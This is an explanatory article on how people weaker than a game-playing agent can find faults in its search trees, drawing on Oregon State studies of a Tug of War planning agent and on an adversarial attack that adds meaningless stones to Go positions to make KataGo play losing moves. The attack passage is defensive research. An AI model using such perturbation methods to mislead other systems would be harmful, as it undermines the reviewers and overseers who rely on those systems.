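# Finding errors in the search trees and explanations of game-playing agents stronger than their reviewers

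## What a search tree shows and what a reviewer can check

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game. Some agents only react to the current position, using a neural network to score every available move and playing the one with the highest score. Other agents plan before they move, working through the moves they might make, the replies their opponent might make and the positions that would follow. An agent's search tree is the branching record of this planning. The strongest chess and Go programs plan in this way and are superhuman, meaning they reliably beat the best human players.

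A reviewer is a person who examines an agent's reasoning for errors. When the agent is superhuman, the reviewer is always the weaker player and cannot follow the whole calculation, since a single search tree may hold thousands of predicted positions. Can the reviewer still find a wrong step in the tree?

It is reasonable to hope that reviewers can find errors in the reasoning of an agent stronger than they are, because people catch arithmetic slips in proofs they could never have written. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, ask nearly the same question and propose breaking the agent's decision into steps small enough for a person to check one at a time against common sense and knowledge of the game. Their paper is one of a small group of Oregon State University studies from 2020 to 2022 that provide the closest evidence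 there is. According to the university's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2021), the computer scientist Alan Fern had led the project since 2017 on a four-year, $7.1 million grant from DARPA, the research agency of the US military.

### How a planning agent decides

A decision point is a moment in the game when the agent must choose an action. The agent chooses by making three kinds of prediction and combining them with a rule.

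The transition model predicts the next state of the game from the current state and both players' actions. In chess, the rules determine what the board looks like after a move, so AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, uses the rules. In a game where dozens of units fight at once and luck plays a part, designers train a neural network to make the prediction instead.

A player may have thousands of possible actions, so the action ranker orders them by how promising they look and the agent searches only the top few. The search can rarely reach the end of the game. It stops after a step or two, and the value function estimates the chance of winning from each state where it stopped. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, describe the three parts as questions: How good is this action in this state? What state will arise if I do this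 and the opponent does that? How good is this state?

Minimax is the combining rule. It scores each action by its outcome after the opponent's best reply, then picks the action with the highest score. Write T for the transition model and V for the value function. A search one step deep from state s picks the action a that achieves

max over a of [ min over b of V(T(s, a, b)) ]

where b runs over the opponent's actions. A deeper search repeats the same calculation from each predicted state T(s, a, b) before it calls on V.

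In an invented example, an agent can make one of two purchases, A or B, and the enemy has two possible replies to each. The value function estimates the agent's chance of winning after A as 0.9 for one reply and 0.3 for the other. After B, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.5. Minimax gives each purchase the lower of its two values, 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent buys B, even though the highest-valued state in the tree follows A. The line the agent expects, B followed by the reply valued at 0.5, is called the principal variation.

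The search combines its predictions using only arithmetic. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) argues that if the planning rule is sound, mistakes must come from the learned parts that supply its inputs. A reviewer weaker than the agent can then focus on whether the predictions are accurate, without having to understand how thousands of them add up to a move.

The argument gives the planner slightly too much credit, because a reviewer could check every prediction in a tree, find no errors, and still not have fully shown that the decision was sound. In the game that the Oregon State team used, both players commit to an action before seeing the other's, whereas minimax assumes the opponent sees the agent's action before replying. Against a simultaneous opponent, the best policy may be to choose randomly among actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, but minimax never randomizes.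 The learned transition model also predicts a single next state where the real game could produce several. The 2021 paper by Lam and colleagues calls this approximation adequate for strong play, and it may be.

### Tug of War and its agent

The team's game is Tug of War, a two-player strategy game that runs on the StarCraft II engine. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, with the players' bases at opposite ends of each. Play proceeds in 30-second waves. Before each wave, both players decide what to buy, and they may buy military buildings in only one lane at a time. Each building produces one unit per wave for the rest of the game. Players can't control the units, which march down their lane and fight whatever they meet.

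Each of the three unit types beats one other: marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. Marines cost 50 minerals (the game's currency), banelings 75 and immortals 200, according to Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. Each player receives 100 minerals a wave, plus 75 for every pylon they own. Pylons are expensive, and a player can own at most three. Players can spend minerals on defence now, or save them and risk a thin front line.

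A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 waves, which takes 20 minutes, the player who owns the most damaged base loses. Bases start with 2,000 health points and cannot heal. The two lanes do not affect each other. A person can learn these rules in half an hour, but can know them perfectly and still play badly.

The agent receives a short list of facts about the game: the wave number, the health of each base, its own unspent money, both players' buildings and pylons, and the number of units of each type in each quarter of each lane. The list omits the health of individual units. At a decision point, the agent keeps its own 20 most promising actions and 10 for the enemy, and predicts the state that each pairing would lead to. It then repeats this step from each of those states, with 5 actions for itself and 3 for the enemy. The search stops there, one minute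 ahead. Only the value function's estimate accounts for the rest of the game, which can last up to 19 more minutes.

That estimate consists of eight probabilities that add up to one. Each base has two, the chance that an enemy destroys it and the chance that it ends the game as the most damaged base. A player's chance of winning is the sum of the four probabilities that favour that player.

The networks learned by self-play. The team kept a pool of earlier agents, trained each new agent until it beat the pool at a high rate or the computing budget ran out, and then selected the best agent. Lam and colleagues report that training took two days, while Khanna and colleagues report around three on a consumer desktop machine. XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, a short guide to the team's software, describes the same process as a loop in which the agent plays an opponent until it usually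 wins, then plays a copy of itself.

One network serves as both the action ranker and the value function, so an error in it can distort both which actions the agent searches and how it scores the results. The team trained this network and the transition model separately, froze them, and then connected them to the search, without training the assembled planner as a whole.

### Which steps a person can check

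The transition model is the easiest component to check. Each of its predictions describes the buildings, troops and health in the game half a minute later, and the rules put many limits on what these can be. For example, a reviewer needs no strategic insight to see that a prediction is wrong if a base gains health.

An estimate of the chance of winning is harder to dispute. *StarCraft II* (2017), a paper on the full commercial game as a challenge for learning agents, notes that even professional commentators often fail to predict the winner, although they see the entire state. Tug of War is far simpler, but its reviewers face the same kind of difficulty. If the agent estimates a 70% chance of winning and the reviewer would have guessed 50%, the rules do not determine who is right.

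The action ranker's mistakes are hard to find for another reason. When it discards a good action, the agent never searches that action, so the tree contains no predicted future for it. A reviewer has to think of the missing action and judge it without help from the tree, which is hard for someone weaker at the game than the agent.

A reviewer can check a search tree only if its states are readable. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, searched over actual Go positions, which anyone who knows the game can read. MuZero, a later DeepMind agent, searches over internal codes that its network has learned, so a reviewer may have the complete search tree and still be unable to check anything in it. Lam and colleagues excluded such agents from their 2022 method because they judged that no existing technique could reliably translate these codes into terms a person understands.

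### Failures and faults

Khanna and colleagues apply to agents the distinction software engineers make between a program's visible misbehaviour and its cause. A failure is a decision that a user can see and judges not good enough, even if the agent recovers and wins. A fault is an error in the agent's underlying reasoning, which may or may not lead to a failure. They compare a failure to a symptom and a fault to a disease.

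The invented example from earlier shows how a wrong estimate can leave the agent's decision unchanged. Suppose the 0.9 after purchase A should have been 0.4. Minimax still scores A at 0.3, because the other reply is worse for the agent, and the agent still buys B. Now suppose instead that the 0.3 should have been 0.8. Then A deserved a score of 0.8, and the agent has passed over the better purchase. Even that mistake may not affect the result if the opponent is too weak to take advantage.

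Win rates are therefore weak evidence that an agent's reasoning is sound. The agent that Lam and colleagues examined in 2022 won 80% to 90% of its games against various agents that do not plan, yet its trees contained states that the rules make impossible. The 2021 case study likewise found that reasoning errors did not necessarily show in the agent's chosen action. An agent can pass its tests through lucky guesses and fail later, when the same error affects its choice of action. In Oregon State University's account, Fern describes the aim as a system that does "the right things for the right reasons". His example of a wrong reason is an agent basing its decisions on the premise that damaged bases can sometimes be repaired.

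When a reviewer plays worse than the agent, looking for faults is also safer than looking for failures. Whether a decision counts as a failure depends on the user's own standards, and a weaker player may mistake a strong decision for an inadequate one. A predicted state that breaks the rules is wrong regardless of how well the reviewer plays.

### Trees compared with other explanations

Most research on explaining game-playing agents has dealt with reactive agents, which have no search tree to show. A common technique is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the network and can show a reviewer that the agent relied on something irrelevant. Another is to display the agent's numerical value for each action, sometimes split into types of predicted reward. Neither display includes intermediate steps, so reviewers must otherwise judge the decision as a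 whole, which they can seldom do when the agent is stronger than they are.

The Oregon State team first tried these displays with a reactive agent in a simple game. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021), by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how 124 people with no training in AI went through 14 decisions with saliency maps, reward bars, both, or no explanation, then wrote down how they thought the agent worked. Only the group with both displays scored significantly better on these descriptions than the group with none. People's success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that any group improved with practice. The team guessed that people struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no coherent model of its world, so it built the planning agent. The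 experiment did not test this guess, because no one in it saw a tree.

A more informative display explains why an agent prefers one action to another. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built a different agent for Tug of War, one that does not search. It first predicts quantities that people understand, such as the damage that banelings will do to the enemy's top base over the rest of the game, and computes the value Q of each action from those predictions alone. The preference for action a over action b in state s then splits exactly into parts:

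Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = the sum over i of θᵢ × Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the difference between the two actions in the i-th predicted quantity, and θᵢ is the weight of that difference in the comparison.

This can expose real errors. In one game the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and had 1,500 minerals, enough to defend. It bought one baneling building there and lost. The breakdown showed that the baneling damage it expected in the top lane had dominated the choice. The developers tentatively traced the misjudgement to training in which the agent had never lost to such an attack. A reviewer can see that the agent forecast heavy damage in the top lane by the end of the game, but the breakdown gives no sequence of intermediate states to compare with the rules.

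Dodge and colleagues compared the tree directly with what a reactive agent could offer. They used the same planning agent for everyone and gave 11 students the tree. Another 11 saw only its top row, the current state and a value for each action, which the researchers call a "search stump". Since both groups watched identical decisions, only the explanation differed. The results, as the later overview by Dodge and colleagues tabulates them, count the remarks in which a participant drew on the explanation to talk about the agent's reasoning:

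| Type of remark | Stump (11 people) | Tree (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a bug | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 people with the tree made at least one such remark, compared with five of the 11 with the stump. The tree gave people more to say about the agent's reasoning, but these are counts of remarks from 22 students and don't measure whether the remarks were correct. The bug-report category even includes remarks that the explanation was confusing.

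The same overview calls the full tree a "sound and complete explanation" of a decision. The tree is complete in that it records every prediction that went into the choice, but it does not explain the predictions themselves. If the transition model predicts two immortals where there should be one, the tree shows both immortals but not what in the network's training produced them.

### How strong the agent is

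The 2021 paper opens with a question about agents that function at a superhuman level. The only evidence that this agent is near that level is one sentence, in which Lam and colleagues judge it "likely better than most humans with some game experience". They report no test against people. The 80% to 90% figure from 2022 is for games against other programs.

Such figures can overstate an agent's strength. The non-searching agent of Lin and colleagues won nearly all its games against the opponent it had trained with, but lost to opponents that were new to it. According to the same paper, the designers set up Tug of War so that people can play against an AI, which would have made a match against human players feasible. The agent's superhuman strength is therefore not established, and some of the people who reviewed it could quite possibly have beaten it.

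How much this weakens the evidence depends on the kind of error. A reviewer doesn't need to play well to notice a base that heals, so one who can spot this error in a middling agent's tree should be able to spot it in a brilliant agent's tree, if it occurs there. But it may not occur, because better training should remove the crudest errors first, and an agent like AlphaZero, which takes its next states straight from the rules, cannot predict an impossible position. A reviewer of the strongest chess and Go programs is therefore left to check the rankings and the estimates of winning chances, the two parts of the tree that a weaker player is least able to dispute.

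## Choosing which decisions and branches to examine

A reviewer can't read a whole search tree, let alone every tree from a game. At each decision point, the Tug of War agent pairs 20 of its own actions with 10 enemy actions, which gives 200 predicted states. From each of those, it pairs 5 of its own actions with 3 enemy actions, which adds 200 × 15 = 3,000 more, for a total of 3,200. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each state would need almost nine hours for one decision.

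Trees from real games are about this large. In their 2022 paper, Lam and colleagues count 103,520 predicted transitions in one lost game of 29 decisions, an average of about 3,570 per decision. At ten seconds each, they would take a reviewer 288 hours, or about seven working weeks. (The paper also gives 1,227 as the most transitions in any one tree. Both figures can't be right, because 29 trees of that size would hold only 35,583.)

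A reviewer who only wants to know whether the agent chose correctly among its 20 actions can skip most of the tree. To confirm that the chosen action is worth at least its score, v, the reviewer must check all 10 enemy replies, but only one good follow-up to each, along with the 3 enemy answers to that follow-up, for a total of 10 + 30 = 40 states. To confirm that a rejected action is worth no more than v, the reviewer needs only one damaging enemy reply and one damaging answer to each of the agent's 5 follow-ups, or 6 states. The 19 rejected actions therefore require 114 states, bringing the total to 154, which takes 26 minutes to check at the same speed.

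Of those 154 checks, 125 involve an estimated chance of winning, which a weaker player can seldom dispute. The shortcut also misses faults in the rest of the tree, and those faults could determine the agent's next choice.

### Where to start

The developers in the 2021 case study by Lam and colleagues chose which decisions to examine largely by intuition. They began with games the agent had lost, expecting that bad reasoning had contributed to the defeats. They had the agent play many games against other agents from its training pool and collected 13 losses. This approach misses faults in games the agent won, including those a stronger opponent would have exploited. A superhuman agent also rarely loses to people, so its reviewers would have to find losses in games against other programs.

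The developers soon stopped looking at early decisions. Most early actions had nearly equal estimated chances of winning, and the states contained little information. Lam and colleagues reason that the scores are similar because a strong agent can recover from a bad opening. But a faulty value function could also produce similar scores. A pylon produces income for the rest of the game, while the search looks only one minute ahead, so the value function has to account for nearly all of the benefit. If it misjudges early investments, a reviewer who skips the opening will miss the error.

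Later in each game, the developers looked at decisions just before a sudden fall in the agent's estimated chance of winning, since a mistake might have caused the fall. This led them to a tree in which a damaged base regained health. However, a fall can also follow a good enemy move or an unlucky fight, and this method misses slow declines.

They also looked for decisions where the estimates varied sharply between actions. Their interface graphed the estimates for the 20 actions in sorted order, which made steep drops easy to see, and they suspected that huge drops marked clear faults. Some steep drops are correct, though. If the enemy is about to destroy a base, defending it may be the only action that doesn't lose. This rule also misses errors where the agent scores all its actions alike but shouldn't.

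The case study did not compare these rules with a random choice of decisions, so it can't show how much time they save.

### Measuring how much a choice matters

A computer could do some of this selection. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed a measure of how much the choice of action matters in a given state. Lam and colleagues call it "criticality" and cite it as a possible aid, but they did not use it. Write Q(s, a) for the agent's estimate of the value of action a in state s. Then

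criticality(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − average over a of Q(s, a)

If four actions have values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.5 and the criticality is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. By the agent's estimates, choosing at random here would lower its chance of winning by 0.4 on average. If the values are 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98, the criticality is only 0.0075, and a program that ranked decisions by criticality would put this one near the bottom.

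The measure can't distinguish a clear choice from a close one. Values of 0.9, 0.89, 0.1 and 0.1 also give a criticality of about 0.4, although the agent's two best actions are nearly tied. Criticality also depends on which actions are included in the average. Including the poor actions that the Tug of War agent's action ranker discards would lower the average and raise the criticality.

Huang and colleagues tested critical states on 60 people recruited online, using two programs that steered a simulated car. One program had trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000, yet they crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps. One group of participants watched a minute of each program's driving, a second saw what each program did in randomly chosen states, and a third saw what each did in ten highly critical states chosen to differ from one another. All participants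 then rated how likely they would be to take control in various traffic situations. Only the group shown critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse program. That group's trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

This is fairly good evidence that people learn more from critical states than from random ones when they understand the task. Huang and colleagues assume this understanding and acknowledge that it may be missing in more complex tasks. Reviewers of a superhuman agent have this problem, and may not know which action is right in a highly critical state.

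Their other experiment, with 72 people and the video game Pong, exposed a second difficulty. Participants trusted a program significantly less after seeing it take a wrong action in a critical state. Their trust did not fall significantly when the displayed set left out a truly critical state, although the omission implied that the program did not treat that state as important. The evidence that such omissions made people more willing to take control was weak.

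### When the agent is confidently wrong

Criticality, sudden falls and sharp variation between actions all depend on the agent's own estimates. If the value function wrongly rates every action as excellent, the estimates stay high and close together, so none of these measures reveals the error. At one decision in the 2021 case study, the agent estimated a 100% chance of winning for every action it had evaluated.

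*Why did my AI Agent Lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) analyses a lost game that shows how this can hide an important decision. At decision point 11, the enemy made nine marine purchases in the bottom lane, where the agent had predicted a single immortal. At decision point 12, the agent rated most of its actions as 98% to 99% likely to win and spent its money in the top lane. Its bottom base began losing health at decision point 13, and the agent later lost the game there.

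A reviewer who sorted decisions by criticality would probably have skipped decision point 12, because the estimates began to swing wildly only at decision point 13, when the damage had started. The reviewer would have found it by looking just before the swings, but this method works only if the estimates eventually reflect the problem.

Anyone can see from the replay when a base loses health or when one side's army outgrows the other's, and a reviewer can use these moments to choose which decisions to examine. The reviewer can also compare what the agent predicted with what happened next. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because minimax assumes the enemy's best reply and a real enemy may choose a worse one. But it gives the reviewer a decision to examine without relying on the agent's confidence.

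Random sampling also avoids the problem, but it can miss errors concentrated in a few decisions. In the 29-decision game from the 2022 paper, the developers used a query rule, a formal description a computer can search for, to find states containing units that no building could have produced. All 663 instances came from three decisions, and 611 of them came from the last decision before the agent lost. A reviewer who examined five decisions at random would have had a 45% chance of including at least one of the three. Starting from the end would have been much quicker, at least in this game.

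### What the display shows first

After the reviewer picks a decision, the display affects which branches they see. The interface in the 2021 case study at first shows only the principal variation, which contains two of the 3,200 predicted states. The reviewer can then open the next-best action at any point, extend a line to the end of the search, and rearrange lines to compare them.

The principal variation is a sensible place to begin because it shows the future the agent expects, but it does not show why the agent rejected the alternatives. In the earlier invented example, where the agent buys B because it undervalues A, the principal variation contains only B, so a reviewer who never opens A cannot find the mistake.

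The version of the interface in the 2021 overview by Dodge and colleagues displays a subset of the possible actions. If designers include only the highest-ranked actions, the reviewer can check whether those deserve their rank, but not whether the agent has undervalued a lower-ranked one. A fixed sample of high-, middle- and low-ranked actions would allow some of both checks. It would also make reviewers' findings easier to compare, because they would all see the same actions. However, they would not see faults in actions outside the sample.

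The tool that Tabatabai and colleagues built helps with the choice of decisions as well as branches. It has three levels:

- At the episode level, charts follow the health of the bases, the armies in each lane and the estimated chances of winning over the whole game. A form asks the reviewer to note when something interesting happened.
- At the decision level, the reviewer predicts what the agent will do, watches the replay and describes what it did. A small panel compares the agent's prediction with the actual result, so a reviewer in a hurry can skip the video.
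- At the explanation level, the search tree appears with most actions collapsed. Each has a one-sentence summary, such as that buying four marines gives a 99.3% chance of winning, and opens to show the predicted states.

Tabatabai and colleagues demonstrate the tool with real data from the agent and an invented user, Jane, who knows StarCraft II but has no expertise in AI. She starts from the falling health of the bottom base and works back to decision point 12. At decision point 13, where the estimates swing, she finds two purchases that differ by one marine but have estimated chances of winning of 98.7% and 0.5%. One marine could conceivably decide a close fight, but a jump that large deserves investigation, and a reviewer doesn't need great skill at the game to notice it.

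The developers wrote Jane's story themselves, so it shows only what a reviewer could do with the tool. The team had earlier studied After-Action Review for AI, its fixed sequence of review questions, but the researchers chose the decisions for those studies in advance and knew that they contained problems. Success in those studies is therefore little evidence that people can find the right decisions on their own. According to XAITK, the software is specific to Tug of War, although its developers believe that the review process would help elsewhere.

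### How much explanation people can use

The Oregon State team had already measured the burden extra explanation places on people, in its experiment with 124 participants and a reactive agent. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the full design. Most participants (97) had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games. The agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of four objects at each decision.

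Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the other 13. Each time, they predicted the tank's target, gave their reasons, and then saw the agent's choice with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither, depending on their group. At the end, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire where people rate factors such as mental demand and time pressure on 21-point scales.

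Seeing both displays improved people's descriptions of the agent (p = 0.005). But people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported mental demand about half a standard deviation higher than those who saw saliency maps alone (p = 0.007). At every decision, the group with both displays also took longer than the researchers had calculated by adding together the extra time each display required. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a shorter report of the same experiment, says that people in that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined.

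More explanation sometimes led to worse predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the group with no explanation was the most accurate. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both displays tried to weigh the tank's health, which objects were enemies and how much health they had, and chose the wrong target.

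The extra material did help a few people find a fault. The agent had learned to expect penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy. Only eight of the 124 participants showed that they understood this, and all eight had seen reward bars.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of combining two kinds of explanation, because the group with both displays could see four rows of saliency maps, while the group with saliency maps alone saw one. The number of maps may account for much of the extra load. The result is still a warning for anyone designing a search tree display, since the combined screen had 120 saliency maps, five for each of 24 reward bars, for an agent with only four possible actions.

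A complete explanation of the Tug of War agent's decision includes all 3,200 predicted states, most of which a usable explanation has to omit. Anderson and colleagues recommend giving explanations on demand. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the people with no explanation predicted the agent's action correctly, so an explanation could only have distracted them. On-demand display keeps the whole tree available without showing it all at once, but the reviewer has to decide which branches to open, and an agent's worst errors may be in a branch the reviewer has no reason to suspect.

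### Asking for a branch in words

A reviewer could ask a question and let software find the relevant part of the tree instead of browsing it. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) tried this with a language model in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Monte Carlo tree search is the planning method behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It runs many simulations and devotes more of them to promising actions, so the tree grows unevenly and some branches contain very little evidence. Earlier systems translated users' questions into formal logic, which experts had to adapt by hand to each new task.

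In the new system, the language model first identifies the state, action or line of play the question concerns. A hand-written check then tests whether the tree holds enough evidence for an answer. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant point. Finally, the language model writes an answer from the recorded values, visit counts and risks.

The extra simulations could help with actions that the agent barely considered, but the reviewer still has to think of the action. The new estimates also come from the same planner, so they may repeat its mistakes.

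The evidence so far is preliminary. Lu and colleagues ran a test without users, based on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a toy game in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The language model identified the right state for 20 questions but the right action for only 15. Fifteen answers contained all the required facts, although the paper's text and table disagree on two of the individual scores.

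An answer can mention the right facts and still get them wrong. In the paper's sample answer, the language model explains why the agent moved left, but it gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% and, a few lines later, as 78.4%. It also discusses only two of the alternatives, without saying why it omits the rest. A reviewer using this summary would need to go back to the tree.

### Keeping track of what has been checked

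Reviewers also need to know when they have done enough. In 2021, Lam and colleagues suggested, as future work, a measure of "testedness" that would indicate how similar each part of a tree is to parts that someone has already verified. It would give reviewers a sense of progress and direct them to unfamiliar states. They did not give a formula for it.

A simple version might measure the share of states that have been verified or closely resemble one that has. Suppose a reviewer has checked 100 of the 3,200 states, and another 700 differ from a checked state by a unit or two. The tree would then count as 25% tested, although the reviewer has looked at about 3% of it.

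Reviewers can safely skip states that resemble ones they have checked only if the agent's networks treat similar states similarly, and they don't always. At decision point 13 in the lost game, one extra marine raised the estimated chance of winning from 0.5% to 98.7%, so verifying one of those estimates would have given a reviewer no good reason to trust the other.

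## Checking predictions against the rules and common sense

Once reviewers open a branch of the tree, they have to decide whether its predictions are right. When Lam and colleagues ran their 2021 case study, they knew of no earlier study that had properly examined search trees as explanations. Of the five participants, three were the main developers of the software and two had designed the agent's architecture and learning algorithms.

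The five reviewers worked together over several sessions for about four hours in total, an average of about 18 minutes for each of the agent's 13 lost games. They went straight to the decisions that looked suspicious and tried to find as many faults as they could. The paper describes five faults as examples, three in the transition model and two in the value function. None is in the action ranker, whose mistakes don't show in the tree.

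### Five faults and the knowledge that exposed them

The easiest fault to recognise was a base that regained health, since damage in Tug of War is permanent. One tree predicted almost no health for the agent's bottom base at decision point 39, but more at decision point 40. The interface shows remaining health in green and damage in red, so the reviewers could see the error without reading any numbers. They suspected that it came from too little practice, because the agent won most of its games late in training and so rarely met situations in which its own bases were close to destruction.

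Another tree predicted two enemy immortals in the bottom lane, although the enemy had no building that could produce them. To notice this error, a reviewer has to check the units on the display against the buildings. The reviewers guessed that the agent had seen too few immortals in that lane to learn which building makes which unit. An immortal building costs four times as much as a marine building, so wrongly predicting two immortals could distort the forecast for the whole lane.

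The next fault showed up only when the reviewers compared two branches. A player can buy in just one lane per wave, and the lanes do not affect each other. In both branches, both players bought in the top lane. The bottom lane could still change, because existing buildings keep producing units and the units keep fighting, but the change had to be the same in both branches. The transition model predicted a different number of marines in the bottom lane of each branch.

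The model gives a single prediction with no randomness, and everything that could affect the bottom lane was identical in both branches, so chance can't explain the difference. At least one of the predictions must be wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which. A reviewer who read one branch at a time could have accepted both.

In another tree, play continued after the game should have ended. The agent's bottom base had roughly zero health in the state predicted for decision point 26, so the agent had lost. The search still predicted a state for decision point 27, and the value function gave the agent some chance of winning from there. Minimax carried that chance back to the start of the tree, so a losing line ranked above an arguably better move.

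The last fault involved two lines of play with slightly different purchases and very similar final states. The value function predicted that the agent would probably win by destroying the enemy's top base in one line and the bottom base in the other. No rule forbids this, so the reviewers relied on the common-sense idea that a small change should not reverse a prediction. That is usually true, but it could fail if two attacks were equally close to success.

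They could see the reversal only because the agent gives a separate probability for each way of winning or losing. Destroying either base wins the game, so a single overall chance of winning might have been nearly the same for both lines.

### The same comparison in Go

Comparing near-identical cases can also expose errors in much stronger agents. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, wrote a program that adds one or two meaningless stones to a Go position. A stone counted as meaningless if a Go agent, using a fairly long search of 800 simulations, judged that placing it helped its owner no more than passing. The program placed the stones inside territory that one player already controlled, where people can quickly see that they change nothing. A move that was good before the stones were added should therefore still be good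 afterwards.

KataGo, a widely used Go program, often failed this test when it ran 50 simulations per move. The attack added two stones to positions from games that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, and in 58% of those games this made KataGo choose a losing move. In one position, KataGo was about to capture a group of white stones, but after the change it rescued four black stones instead, giving up far more territory than it saved. Amateur players checked a set of these examples and confirmed that KataGo's move was obviously inferior in 90% of them.

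Here, people weaker than a strong agent could recognise its mistakes. But they did not find the positions themselves, and Lan and colleagues had designed the attack to produce mistakes that people could easily verify. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how well amateurs would do with KataGo's ordinary errors. KataGo was also harder to mislead when it searched longer. Lan and colleagues defend using 50 simulations by pointing out that the best Go agents are already superhuman with that few.

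### What the case study leaves open

The 2021 study shows that people can find real errors in a search tree by checking its steps, but not how much the tree helped, because nobody looked for errors in the same games without it. The developers might have found some of the five errors by printing the transition model's predictions and scanning them for impossible numbers.

No one counted the faults that the group missed, so its recall, the share of the faults present that it found, is unknown. One way to measure recall is to plant errors in the tree beforehand and count how many the reviewers report. Precision, the share of reported faults that are real, is also unknown because the people who reported the faults also judged whether they were real, although this hardly matters for impossible states.

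The reviewers' knowledge of the system is a more serious limitation. They knew what each network took as input, how it had been trained and which situations were probably rare in its training. Lam and colleagues deliberately chose experts because they will probably be the first to use such tools, and because it makes sense to test whether experts succeed before testing anyone else. That is a fair start, but an outsider might do much worse. The five reviewers also worked as a group, so the study can't show what any one of them would have found alone.

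They also had no set procedure. The paper compares unguided review to looking for a needle in a haystack and suggests a structured process may be needed. Oregon State University later reported that people found markedly more bugs when they used the team's tools in a more structured way.

The explanations for the faults are still guesses. The developers proposed more training in the situations where the faults occurred, but the paper doesn't report retraining the agent, so it can't confirm that too little training was the cause. It also doesn't show that any of the faults made the agent lose a game.

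### Which faults change the decision

A wrong prediction affects the agent's choice only if it changes which action has the highest minimax score. Suppose the agent can take action A or B, and the enemy has two replies to each. The value function rates A at 0.70 and 0.60 after the two replies, and B at 0.80 and 0.55. Minimax scores A at 0.60 and B at 0.55, so the agent picks A.

If A's 0.70 should have been 0.95, A still scores 0.60, so this error of 0.25 doesn't change the decision. If B's 0.55 should have been 0.65, an error of only 0.10, the agent should have picked B.

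The same reasoning gives a threshold for each estimate, assuming that the other three are correct:

| Estimate | Agent's value | B becomes the better choice if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| A, one reply | 0.70 | below 0.55 |
| A, other reply | 0.60 | below 0.55 |
| B, one reply | 0.80 | (no value does this) |
| B, other reply | 0.55 | above 0.60 |

A reviewer with little time should check whether A is overrated or B's worse outcome is underrated, and can skip checking the 0.80.

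Minimax also depends only on the order of the estimates. If the value function rated all four outcomes 0.15 too high, the agent would still pick A. An error that inflates every estimate equally therefore doesn't change the agent's play, which is some reassurance to a reviewer who thinks a 70% chance of winning looks too high but can't prove it. The inflated figure would still mislead someone who used it to decide whether to trust the agent in that position.

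Some of the five faults are more dangerous than others by this standard. When play continues after a base is destroyed, the line's true value is zero. If A's 0.60 came from such a line, A's score should be 0 and the agent should choose B. The reversed forecast about top and bottom bases could be nearly harmless, because minimax uses the overall chance of winning, which may have been about the same in both lines.

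The destroyed base is the only one of the five for which Lam and colleagues report an effect on how the agent ranked its options. For the others, they say that the error could alter a decision. A computer could check whether it does by correcting the faulty state, rescoring it with the value function and repeating the minimax calculation. The reviewer would need to know what the corrected state should be, but would not need to be good at the game.

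Even a fault that changes nothing in one tree is worth reporting, because the same network may repeat it where two actions are almost tied.

### Errors that come from the planner

The argument for checking only the predictions depends on the planner being sound. In 2021, Lam and colleagues called the search tree a "sound certificate" of the agent's decision and claimed that an agent with perfect learned components would play perfectly. In their 2022 paper, they more cautiously present the planner's soundness as an assumption.

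One of the five faults casts doubt on the stronger claim. Lam and colleagues concede that continuing the search after a base was destroyed could count as an error in how the planner builds the tree, because the planner should have treated roughly zero health as zero and stopped.

Pruning, in which the planner discards actions, can also produce a bad decision from good predictions. In the example, suppose the planner discards the enemy reply that holds B to 0.55. B's score rises to 0.80 and the agent picks B, although every prediction left in the tree is correct. A defender of the argument would blame the action ranker, a learned component, and would often be right. In KataGo's mistake with the four black stones, for example, the network gave the correct move such a low initial probability that 50 simulations were not enough for the search to find that the move was good.

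But part of the problem can lie in how the planner uses the ranking. At each state it searches from, the Tug of War agent makes one short list of enemy purchases, ten at the first step and three at the second, and pairs each purchase it is considering with that same list. An enemy purchase that is poor in general but perfect against one plan may not make the list, even if the ranker judges general quality accurately.

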